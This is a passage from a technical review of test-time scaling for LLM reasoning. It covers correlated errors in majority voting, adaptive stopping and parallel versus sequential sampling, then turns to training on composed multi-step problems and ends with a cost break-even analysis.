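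Score each chain 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the single-chain accuracy. The average score of N independent chains has variance p(1 − p)/N. If every pair of chains has correlation r, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)r)

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent chains would have. That effective number is

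N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.3, 16 chains are equivalent to 16/5.5, or about 2.9, independent chains. Eight chains are already equivalent to about 2.6, and no number of chains can be equivalent to more than 1/r, or about 3.3. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

A model samples each chain without seeing the others, so the chains are independent on any one question. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes the correlation between them to differences in difficulty across questions. If one chain is right, the question is probably easy for the model, so the next chain is likely to be right too. The paper measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. At those values, any number of chains would be equivalent to at most 1.9 independent chains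 at the low end and 1.03 at the high end.

The effective number describes the variance of an average and is only a rough guide to votes. In an invented example, two tests have questions with two possible answers each. On test A, the model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 55% on the rest. On test B, it is right 77.5% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% on the rest.

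Both tests have a single-chain accuracy of 70% and a correlation of about 0.11, so the formula gives 16 chains an effective number of 6.1 on both. But with unlimited chains, a vote reaches 100% on test A and only 80% on test B, the ceiling described earlier, because a fifth of test B's questions are wrong-mode questions. *Odds Law* proves that if a test has no wrong-mode questions, correlation only slows the vote's approach to 100%.

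Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPE*, found the same limit in practice when they sampled 256 chains per question from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a 2025 Harvard-MIT contest. Voting accuracy stopped rising after about 20 chains, while pass@k continued to rise. Later chains still produced new correct answers, but too rarely to win a vote. Beyond that point, a better aggregator can help more than additional chains.

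Extra chains also help less when the model reasons at length. In Althoubi's experiments, going from one chain to eight raised accuracy about three times as much with reasoning off as with it on, partly because reasoning left fewer errors to fix.

### Making the chains differ

If shared errors limit the benefit, one remedy is to make the chains less alike. Nitarach tried this by telling some of the eight attempts to begin with small cases, others to work backwards from the constraints, and others to classify the problem and apply a standard technique. With the ordinary prompt, the larger model gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 out of 50 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With three mixtures of prompts, it solved 40, 40 and 38, so the mixtures made no detectable difference.

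Each alternative strategy scored 36 to 39 when all eight attempts used it, which was below the baseline, so any gain from variety had to make up for weaker attempts. The paper's calculation can't support Nitarach's argument that random sampling had already brought the correlation between errors to zero or below. For any problem with both right and wrong attempts, the formula returns −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, which is −0.14 for eight, whatever the true correlation.

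Training can make reasoning paths more alike. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, studied models that write two paths side by side within one response, summarize them and continue. They reproduced an earlier training method, Parallel-R1, and collected 1,156 pairs of paths from the resulting model. GPT-5-mini rated the similarity of each pair, and 61.81% scored 0.9 or higher. In many pairs, the second path paraphrased the first.

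They attribute this to the reward, which depends on the final answer and not on whether the paths differ. Training therefore pushes both paths toward whichever line of reasoning most reliably produces a correct answer.

Their remedy adds a small reward when the first tokens of the two paths differ. The reward applies in only two of every ten training steps so that the model doesn't sacrifice correctness for variety. The distance between the paths' vocabularies, where 0 means identical and 1 means no shared words, then rose from 0.53–0.58 to 0.89–0.93.

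Accuracy improved much less. Across four math tests, single-response accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Pass@16 rose by 1.7 points on two of the tests and by 6.2 on AIME 2024. Another table in the paper lists a lower AIME 2024 score for the same model, which would make that gain 3.1 points. The paths can start with different words and still follow the same strategy.

The more varied paths also did not make the model more efficient than ordinary reasoning. Its responses were shorter, averaging 1,584 tokens compared with 1,783 for a model trained to write a single chain. But it used more tokens per solved problem, 3,785 against 3,544, which implies that the single-chain model solved more problems in that measurement.

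Guo and colleagues instead have the model first write four short outlines, each with a different approach, and then one path for each outline. Training alternates between an outline stage and a path stage. In the outline stage, the model writes four paths for each of its four outlines, and the reward is the share of the 16 paths that reach the right answer. In the path stage, each path's reward depends on its own answer.

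They compared this with four independent paths from a model trained for the same number of steps. Both versions started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows average accuracy over six math benchmarks.

| How the system picks an answer | Independent paths | Outlined paths |
|---|---|---|
| One path at random | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Vote of four | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Merge by a separate reasoning model | 48.8% | 50.8% |
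| Oracle (pass@4) | 47.2% | 50.6% |

With outlines, voting gained 3.9 points, but a single random path gained 2.9. The gap between one path and the oracle, which measures what variety could add, grew only from 11.6 to 12.1 points. The outlines therefore seem to have helped mainly by improving each path. This fits their reward, which is an average and doesn't directly favor four different outlines.

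Over 256 samples, the outlined paths gave 27.6 different answers per question, against 23.5 for independent paths, and the correct paths were about 15% shorter. Voting accuracy on AIME 2025, however, fell from 24.6% to 22.8%.

### One budget for every question

Most evaluations sample the same number of chains for every question. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* measures how many of those chains each question needs. It tests four open models on seven question sets, with three ways to pick an answer: a vote, a reward model and a perfect selector.

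For each of the 84 combinations, the researchers found the N, up to 128, that gave the highest accuracy on the whole set, taking the smallest when several tied. They did the same for each question separately, then divided each question's best N by the set's best N and averaged the ratios.

The average was below 1 in 79 of the 84 combinations, and below 0.5 in 78. It was 0.06 when Qwen3-4B voted on MATH-500, so a typical question needed only a small fraction of the chains it received.

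Extra chains help only some questions. Questions on which accuracy rises steadily with the number of chains, N, account for most of the gain in average accuracy, so they determine the best N for the whole set. All the other questions get that many chains too, even when one would be enough.

The calculation probably overstates the waste a sensible user would see, because it uses the N with the highest accuracy even if a quarter as many chains would score almost as well. Finding the best N for each question also requires known answers.

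### Stopping when the answers agree

Without known answers, a system can sample a few chains at a time and stop when they agree. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes the stopping rule of Adaptive-Consistency (2023), which compares the leading answer's votes, v₁, with the runner-up's, v₂. The rule initially treats every possible share for the leader as equally likely, so after the votes the share follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when the probability that the share exceeds one half passes a threshold.

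With a threshold of 95%, sampling continues at three votes to none (93.75%) and stops at four to none (96.9%). If one vote dissents, sampling continues at five to one (93.75%) and stops at six to one (96.5%). *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* also uses this rule, but it alternates between solutions in words and solutions written as programs, and treats agreement between the two kinds as strong evidence.

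Other methods use different signals, and *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews several of them. ESC stops when all the answers in a recent window agree. ReASC adds the probabilities of the tokens in each chain, and RASC uses a trained network to estimate the quality of the reasoning. DSC and BlendASC divide computation across a set of questions according to how difficult or uncertain each seems.

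*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer stopping rules whose statistical guarantees hold no matter when sampling stops. One rule guarantees that an answer has an absolute majority, and another that it is the model's single most probable answer. Neither guarantees that the answer is correct, so both rules, like voting, are weak on questions where the model's most probable answer is wrong.

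Under the bound given earlier for voting, halving the leading answer's margin quadruples the number of chains needed. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* cites results in which best-of-N selection with a verifier, a procedure that checks solutions, needs a number of samples that grows only in proportion to the inverse of the margin.

Stopping early saves tokens, but waiting for each batch to finish before starting the next loses the speed of parallel sampling. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* measured this tradeoff for several stopping rules, using Qwen3-4B. The table shows results on GPQA relative to a vote that runs all its chains at once. That vote uses the best N for the test, chosen with known answers.

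| Method | Peak memory | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chains at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 65.2% |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 0.21 | 2.11 | 65.0% |
| ESC | 0.32 | 1.97 | 65.1% |
| DSC | 0.36 | 3.92 | 64.2% |
| DeepConf (uses the model's confidence) | 0.49 | 3.20 | 64.9% |
| LANBO (predicts N in advance) | 0.27 | 0.46 | 65.2% |

The four rules that decide during sampling used less memory but took two to four times as long. Across all seven question sets with this model, they were faster than running everything at once in only one of 28 results.

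LANBO, the paper's own method, chooses the number of chains, N, before sampling any. As the model reads the question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers that represents the text. A small network for each layer predicts the best N from these numbers, and LANBO combines the predictions, giving more weight to layers that had smaller errors on validation data. It then samples that many chains in parallel.

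Across the seven sets, LANBO took between 40% and 79% of the standard time for Qwen3-4B, including the time to train the predictors. Accuracy rose or fell by less than one point. However, LANBO needs access to the model's internal numbers and a new set of predictors for each model.

### Stopping when the shortest chains finish

Hassid and colleagues avoid waiting for the longest chain with short-m@k, a method that starts k chains together and stops them all as soon as m have finished reasoning. It then takes a vote among those m chains, breaking ties in favor of the shortest. If L₍ₘ₎ is the length of the m-th shortest chain, the wait is L₍ₘ₎ instead of the longest length, and the total number of reasoning tokens is Σ min(Lᵢ, L₍ₘ₎).

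The method works because a model's shorter chains for a question are more often right than its longer ones. The table shows average accuracy on three 30-problem math contests when the researchers sampled up to 20 chains per problem and picked one by length.

| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
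| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

This pattern holds only within a question. Hard problems took up to 2.9 times as many tokens as easy ones, so a single length limit for all questions would hurt performance on the hard ones. For the same problem, a long chain often means the search went badly. Correct chains contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which the researchers used as signs of backtracking. Picking the shortest chain helped less on GPQA Diamond's science questions, where R1-670B scored slightly lower with its shortest chain (75.8%) than with a random one (76.2%).

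Taking the first chain to finish works best on a small token budget. LN-Super-49B reached 57% accuracy this way with about 60% of the tokens that voting needed. For the other three models, voting did better once the budget passed 45,000 to 100,000 tokens per question, depending on the model.

Waiting for only the first three chains to finish was the better compromise. It beat a full vote at every token budget on the math contests, and with five chains from R1-32B it was also a third faster. Starting more chains shortens the wait for the first three, because a larger group is more likely to include some short ones, but it lengthens the wait for a full vote.

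### Parallel or sequential attempts

A system could also make its attempts one after another, each building on the previous ones. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared this with independent parallel attempts in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. In the sequential version, the prompt contained either the latest solution or all earlier ones, followed by a request to answer again. With the same number of solutions, parallel sampling did better on AIME 2025 and on LiveCodeBench programming problems. They tested three possible explanations for the gap.

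One possible explanation for parallel sampling's advantage is that it has an aggregator, while sequential sampling returns its last solution. Aggregating the sequential solutions in the same way narrowed the gap on programming problems but didn't close it. On math problems, the gap remained or widened even with a perfect selector, so the sequential attempts included a correct solution less often.

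Another possibility was that the longer prompt distracted the model. To test this, the researchers put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each programming question and sampled in parallel as before. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems per attempt without the extra code and 63.2% with all 32,000 tokens, so length alone was not the cause.

The evidence favored the remaining explanation, that earlier solutions discourage the model from trying something new. By the eighth round, models that saw the full history reasoned for fewer than 2,000 tokens on average and sometimes repeated the previous solution word for word. On one AIME problem whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in two consecutive rounds with almost identical reasoning. For every model compared, sequential solutions were also more similar to each other than parallel ones were.

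When the prompt included the errors from all of a program's tests, including the hidden ones used for grading, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. A real user wouldn't have those hidden tests, but the experiment shows that sequential attempts can work when each round brings new information about what went wrong.

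The comparison matches the number of solutions, not the number of tokens. Later sequential attempts involve less reasoning and so use fewer tokens, which means the gap might be smaller at equal compute. In Farmanfarmaian's merging experiment, models also reasoned much less after reading earlier solutions. Sequential sampling takes longer in any case, because each attempt has to finish before the next begins.

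A single chain can also branch while the model is writing it. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to mark two kinds of work that can run in parallel: subtasks, whose results are all necessary, and trials, which test competing ideas. The software runs the branches at the same time and returns their text to the main chain. On AIME 2024, this was 1.38 to 1.62 times as fast as sequential execution, and the hardest problems took 487 seconds instead of 716. The model's total output was about 1.7 times as long as its longest sequential path, but this ratio overstates the time saved compared with an ordinary chain. With the strongest reward for trials, the ratio rose from 1.27 to 1.71 because the model wrote more in total, even though the longest path grew from 14,100 to 15,700 tokens. The extra branches raised average accuracy on four math benchmarks from 82.2%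 to 84.7% but did not shorten the wait.

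## Training on problems built from several earlier ones

The methods described so far use extra computation on every question a user asks. The extra work can instead be done in advance, during training. Researchers combine existing practice problems into composed problems, which require the reasoning from every part. A model trained on them can then answer a user's question with a single chain.

### MathFusion's three ways of joining problems

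Pei and colleagues started from 15,000 problems, half from GSM8K and half from MATH, a larger collection of competition problems. They paired each problem with the most similar other one by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then fused each pair in three ways and wrote solutions to the resulting problems.

Two invented problems illustrate the differences. In one, a bakery packs 6 boxes of 8 rolls each, 48 in all. In the other, a café starts the day with 30 rolls and sells 3 an hour for 7 hours, leaving 9.

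| Fusion | New problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | A bakery packs 6 boxes with 8 rolls in each and sends them to a café that has no other rolls. The café sells 3 an hour for 7 hours. How many are left? | 6 × 8 = 48, then 48 − 21 = 27 |
| Parallel | A bakery packs 5 boxes with 8 rolls in each, and a café has 30 rolls. Together they sell 3 an hour for 7 hours. How many are left in total? | 40 + 30 − 21 = 49 |
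| Conditional | A bakery packs 6 boxes with 8 rolls in each. A café starts the day with 30 rolls and sells 3 an hour for 7 hours. Which has more rolls at the end of the day? | 48 against 9, so the bakery |

Sequential fusion uses the answer to one problem as an input to the other. Parallel fusion combines the two into a new problem and may change the numbers, as with the 5 boxes here. Conditional fusion leaves both problems unchanged and adds a question that compares them.

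Pei and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the problems and their written solutions, a procedure called supervised fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests. DART-Math is a rival dataset that mostly adds new solutions to hard existing problems.

| Training data | Examples | DeepSeekMath-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
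| Original problems | 15,000 | 27.5% | 18.0% | 22.2% |
| With conditional fusion | 30,000 | 42.3% | 26.1% | 31.3% |
| With parallel fusion | 30,000 | 45.3% | 29.9% | 35.3% |
| With sequential fusion | 30,000 | 45.7% | 29.9% | 35.6% |
| With all three | 60,000 | 47.5% | 36.1% | 39.0% |
| Sample of DART-Math | 60,000 | 47.4% | 32.9% | 37.6% |
| All of DART-Math | about 590,000 | 49.4% | 38.8% | 39.7% |

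The three kinds of fusion together added about 18 points on average. Conditional fusion helped least, perhaps because comparing two finished answers requires no new mathematics.

Much of the 18 points comes from having more good training data of any kind. At 60,000 examples, MathFusion beat DART-Math by only 0.1 to 3.2 points, depending on the model. But the type of data does matter, since MetaMath, which includes reworded versions of existing problems, brought Llama3-8B to only 29.9% with the same number of examples. The full DART-Math was 0.7 to 2.7 points better than MathFusion, but it is ten times as large.

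GPT-4o-mini is also stronger than the models being trained, so its solutions alone might have explained the gain. To check this, the researchers had it rewrite the solutions to the original problems and trained Llama3-8B on both versions. Average accuracy rose only from 22.2% to 23.5%. It improved on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the training problems, but fell on three of the other four tests.

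Some fusions failed, such as one that asked for the smallest integer with six odd and twelve even divisors and then, separately, for the smallest integer with exactly ten divisors. GPT-4o-mini judged 5.6% of the fused problems unreasonable even after five attempts to rewrite them. Removing these changed Llama3-8B's average from 39.0% to 39.1%. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the problems, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

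Each doubling of the number of fused problems raised accuracy by about the same amount. Mixing the two datasets did better than enlarging either one. Llama3-8B did best when trained on MathFusion plus 120,000 DART-Math examples, scoring 1.4 points higher than with the full DART-Math while using less than a third as much data.

### h1: chains that grow by stages

MathFusion joins two problems at a time and needs a written solution to each combined problem. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) chains up to five GSM8K problems and trains with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which needs only the final answer.

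In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times as much, $100. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much as her parents, so she still needs $5. The last problem uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. A model that forgot to convert the minutes would give Weng $12, leave Betty $15 short and have James write 3,120 pages. Checking the final answer therefore tests the whole chain, although the reward doesn't show where an error occurred.

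Their model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors on successive problems were independent, it would solve 0.828², or about 69%, of two-problem chains. It actually solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues explain the shortfall with a second quantity, σ, the reliability with which the model keeps track of its work across problems. For two problems,

accuracy = p² × σ

where p is the accuracy on one problem. This gives σ = 0.351/0.685, or about 0.51.

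The model trained on single problems for 200 steps, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, a schedule called a curriculum. The table shows accuracy by chain length. The three alternative schedules in the middle rows used the same amount of computation.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
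| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Lengths 1 to 5 in stages | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

After the staged training, σ for two problems was 0.585/0.739, or about 0.79. Better accuracy on single problems alone would have raised the two-problem score only to about 38%, close to the result of training on single problems. Most of the improvement therefore came from handling chains better.

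Training on chains of five alone failed because the model almost never solved them and, as with AggLM, it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. At a success rate of 3.6%, only about a quarter of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, even if all problems were equally hard. At 35%, the success rate for chains of two, about 97% of groups would contain one.

Each stage also prepares the model for the next one. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. Motwani and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length if training starts at the full length, but only in proportion to the length if training proceeds in stages. The proof assumes that the model keeps what it learned in earlier stages.

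They also tested whether extra sampling could have produced the same gain. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the staged model had a higher pass@k than the original model at every number of attempts up to 128. The advantage of ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems soon disappeared as the number of attempts grew. On these problems, sampling more chains from the original model could not replace the staged training, even with a perfect selector.

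The gains carried over to ordinary tests, though they were smaller. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning on GSM8K. On AIME 2024, it rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after the ordinary training, but this gain is fewer than two of the 30 problems. The largest change outside mathematics was in propositional logic, where accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1%. Accuracy on geometry fell from 3.7% to 2.6%.

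Composed problems are easy to produce when a program can build them from existing ones. Where long problems are hard to obtain, the researchers found that a training set with more short chains and fewer long ones could work as well, but the model had to train on more tokens in total.

### R-HORIZON: longer chains for a reasoning model

*R-HORIZON* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, uses a chaining method that keeps each problem's original answer. A program replaces an essential number m in the next problem with a placeholder v and defines v by the previous answer a:

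v = a + (m − a)

In the bakery example, a is 48 and m is 30, so the composed problem says that the café starts with v rolls, where v is the bakery's total minus 18. A correct solver gets v = 30 and the café's original answer of 9. No one has to write or check a new solution, as they would with sequential fusion, which changes the café's answer to 27. The drawback of the composed problem is that the link is artificial, since nothing in the story explains the 18.

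The researchers first used such chains as a test. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of AIME 2025 problems one at a time but only 24.6% of chains of five, where every answer had to be right. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 51% of the chains. Few failures came from calculating the link between problems. Most were ordinary mistakes on individual problems, and models also often stopped before the end. In these chains, a 7-billion-parameter model typically made its errors after 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter one after 8,000 to 10,000. The σ that h1 measures may therefore depend less on passing numbers along than on keeping up the quality of the work over a long response.

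They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on chained problems. To keep the problems within the model's reach, as the stages in h1 did, they used only combinations that it should solve more than a quarter of the time, judging by its accuracy on the parts. The table shows results on four mathematics tests, including AIME 2024, and on composed versions of them. The composed versions chain eight problems each for MATH-500 and two each for the other three tests.

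| Training data | AIME 2024 | Ordinary tests, average | Composed tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.3% | 66.4% | 20.1% |
| Single problems | 57.9% | 74.3% | 21.3% |
| Chains of two | 65.4% | 76.1% | 36.5% |
| Chains of two, every answer must be right | 64.6% | 75.9% | 40.2% |
| Chains of four | 62.9% | 73.7% | 43.2% |
| One to four problems, mixed | 57.1% | 72.8% | 43.1% |

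Training on chained problems raised the average score on composed tests by 15 to 22 points over training on single problems. The gain on ordinary tests is much less certain. Chains of two led single problems by 7.5 points on AIME 2024, which amounts to about two problems, and scored slightly below them on two of the other three tests. Chains of four and the mixture had lower averages on ordinary tests than single problems.

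Rewarding only the last answer worked nearly as well as requiring every answer to be right. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes this as implicit supervision of the process, because a model normally has to solve the first problem before it can solve the second. That study trained four models on chains of two problems and tested them on chains of three. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.

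### Composable Chains-of-Thought

A developer can't write a composed problem for every combination of skills users might need. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare a model to combine skills while training it on one skill at a time.

The skills were simple, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or multiplying a letter's numeric character code by a number. A combined question might ask for the letter after "a" and then for that letter's code times 3. The letter is "b", whose code is 98, so the final answer is 294. A model that has learned both skills separately often applies only one of them, because its training examples never included one solution following another.

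They address this by changing the training examples. In some, the solution directly follows the question, and a marker labels it as an early part of the reasoning. In others, a string of random letters takes the place of an earlier solution, and a different marker labels the real solution as the last part. This teaches the model to solve its task after unrelated text. Random letters worked better than more realistic filler.

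When a user asks a combined question, the program adds the first marker and lets the model write a solution, then adds the last marker and lets it continue. This requires knowing in advance how many skills the question needs.

To put several skills into one model, the researchers either trained it on all of them together or trained a separate model for each skill and merged their parameters. If θ₀ stands for the original parameters and θᵢ for those of the model that learned skill i, the merged parameters are

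θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ αᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

where αᵢ sets how strongly skill i counts. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on combined tasks it had never practiced.

| Combined task | Ordinary chains, trained together | With placeholders, trained together | Ordinary chains, merged | With placeholders, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter, then multiplication | 3.6% | 96.3% | 70.4% | 95.4% |
| Joining letters, then next letter | 60.9% | 63.3% | 54.8% | 19.2% |
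| Joining letters, then multiplication | 72.1% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

On one task, adding the placeholders raised the share of responses in which the jointly trained model used both skills from 0% to 98.9%. On the other two tasks, the gain from joint training was about two points, and one merged model got much worse.

Practice on composed questions usually added more. Yin and colleagues gave the models up to 500 composed questions with answers but no solutions, had them attempt each one, and trained them on the correct attempts. On joining letters and then finding the next letter, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 86.9% with placeholders and from 60.9% to 82.1% without them. The older Llama 2 7B rose from 6.5% to 69.6% with placeholders but stayed at zero without them, because it produced no correct attempts to learn from.

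The benefit was small on real mathematics. In a test on MATH with several skills per subject, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.2% with worked examples in the prompt, 44.6% after training on ordinary chains, and 46.5% after training with placeholders.

### Why separately learned steps can join

A model can learn from some texts that A leads to B and from others that B leads to C, without seeing A and C together. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that reasoning chains are useful because training data is local in this way. They proved for a simple chain of variables that passing through B gives a less biased estimate of C than going straight from A. In their experiments, intermediate steps helped only when the training data came in overlapping local clusters. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*,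 tested the idea with a task called FTCT ("fragmented at training, chained at testing"). Their models saw only fragments of a larger chain of dependencies during training. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, the models could still write out the complete chain if they were complex enough and the training data was similar enough to the test.

### The dispute over composed examples

These results show that joining is possible, but researchers disagree about how much practice on composed problems a model needs before it can combine skills reliably. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that reinforcement learning can teach composition to a model that already has the separate skills. Their tasks use functions that transform strings of text, for example by reversing them. A composed problem feeds the output of one function into another.

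This study used the composed problems during reinforcement learning. Its datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face include one for an earlier fine-tuning stage, 500,000 reinforcement-learning problems at level one, 500,000 more at level two, and a test set at level eight, where the level is the depth of composition. Yuan and colleagues also report that the ability carried over to a second task for which the model had learned only the separate skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced neither effect.

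Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman came to a different conclusion in *Select and Improve* (June 2026). They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic in a number system with 11 elements, shuffling the symbols for every problem so that the model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others the unknown starting number. Composed problems chained several of these, with each answer used in the next part.

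They trained two versions of the model on worked solutions to single problems, and one version also saw solutions to two-part problems. Both then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part solutions improved substantially, while the other did not improve, although it had the individual skills. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning extends an existing ability to combine skills but does not create one, and they acknowledge that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

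Another of their experiments fits this view. A model can solve these problems forward from the start or backward from the result, and each method suits one kind of problem. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, a model trained only on forward solutions went from 57.0% to 58.3%. One trained on both kinds went from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly by learning which method to use for which problem, without inventing a new one.

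*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) directly compared training on separate skills with training on chains. The study used operations on data structures, which programs use to organize information. A single operation might insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A chain might follow this by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

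Reinforcement learning on single operations improved performance on those operations but barely helped with chains of them. Training on chains substantially improved performance on chains, and it improved single operations about as much as training on them directly. This pattern held for models from three families when the chains mixed insertions and deletions, and it was strongest when the work split into branches that later had to be combined. In a small trial with software tools, training on requests that needed one tool call also did little for requests that needed several.

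He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the chance of failing a chain:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, and C measures how poorly the single-operation training covers the situations that arise along a chain. C is normally at least as large as the number of steps. With a 2% error rate and ten steps, the bound is at least 20%, and it is higher if the chain leads to situations that are rare in that training. Conversely, a model that completes chains must get single operations right, because every chain begins with one.

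Although the models trained for the same number of steps, the one trained on chains got more practice. Each chain contained five to ten operations, so that model carried out more operations per problem and probably wrote more tokens, which may explain some of its advantage.

| Study | Training before reinforcement learning | Problems in reinforcement learning | Result on composed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
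| Yuan and colleagues | Separate functions | Functions nested two deep | Learns new compositions |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single problems | Three to five parts | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Single problems and two-part problems | Three to five parts | Large gain |
| He and colleagues | General-purpose chat model | Single operations | Little or no gain |
| He and colleagues | General-purpose chat model | Chains of operations | Large gain |

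The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. None of them found that practice on separate skills was enough, and h1's run on single problems gave the same result. *OMEGA* (2025) also reports this for mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two skills separately, models often solved more than 69% of the problems for each skill but usually failed when a problem needed both. The studies disagree about whether composed problems in the reinforcement-learning stage are enough, or whether the model must first see worked solutions to some.

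The length of the first composed problems may account for much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues included compositions of two functions, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to chains of three to five. If the model almost never completed a three-part problem at the start, it had almost no rewards to learn from. The model in h1 similarly learned little from chains of five alone. A run that began reinforcement learning with two-part problems would test this. If that run succeeded, the worked solutions in the earlier training would be only one way to get the first successes.

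The models' earlier training also differs. The chat models in He and colleagues' study had already read large amounts of text that combines steps, so composition was not necessarily new to them. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by using a small model whose entire training data the researchers knew. The model first learned chains of elementary rules for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer then let it solve new problems that it had rarely solved before this step, even with many more samples. Repeatedly training the model on its own correct attempts helped at first, but the gains then leveled off.

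This result supports Yuan and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning can build new strategies, but the model had already practiced chains of rules. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 of Yuan and colleagues' functions and varies the composed examples in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy at several depths of composition. The paper treats the two stages as complementary, with fine-tuning on composed solutions followed by reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer.

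A trained model may also compose skills in one arrangement but fail in another with the same number of steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied composition in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Any puzzle with more than two numbers is a composed problem. Reinforcement learning alone let models solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practiced and with new solution structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 4) before deeply nested ones such as 5 + (3 × (7 − 2)), and continued to struggle when the nesting was on the right.

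### When training pays for itself

Let T be the one-time cost of training, including the data, and suppose the untrained model needs N chains at a cost of c each. The trained model needs one chain at a cost of c′, so it saves Nc − c′ per question. The savings cover the training cost after

Q = T / (Nc − c′)

questions. If both models' chains cost the same, the denominator is (N − 1) × c. With $5,000 of training, and one chain in place of sixteen at $0.01 each, the saving is 15 × $0.01 = $0.15 per question. Training pays for itself after 5,000/0.15, or about 33,000 questions. If the trained model's chain is twice as expensive, the saving falls to $0.14 and the break-even point rises to about 36,000.

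This calculation is valid only if the trained model's single chain is as accurate as the sixteen chains it replaces. Suppose it makes an error on an additional share δ of questions, and each error costs D. The formula becomes

Q = T / (Nc − c′ − δD)

If the trained model makes one extra error per hundred questions and each error costs $10, the saving per question falls from $0.15 to $0.05, and the break-even point triples to 100,000 questions. If each error costs $15, the saving is zero and training never pays for itself. If the trained model is more accurate, δ is negative and training pays for itself sooner.

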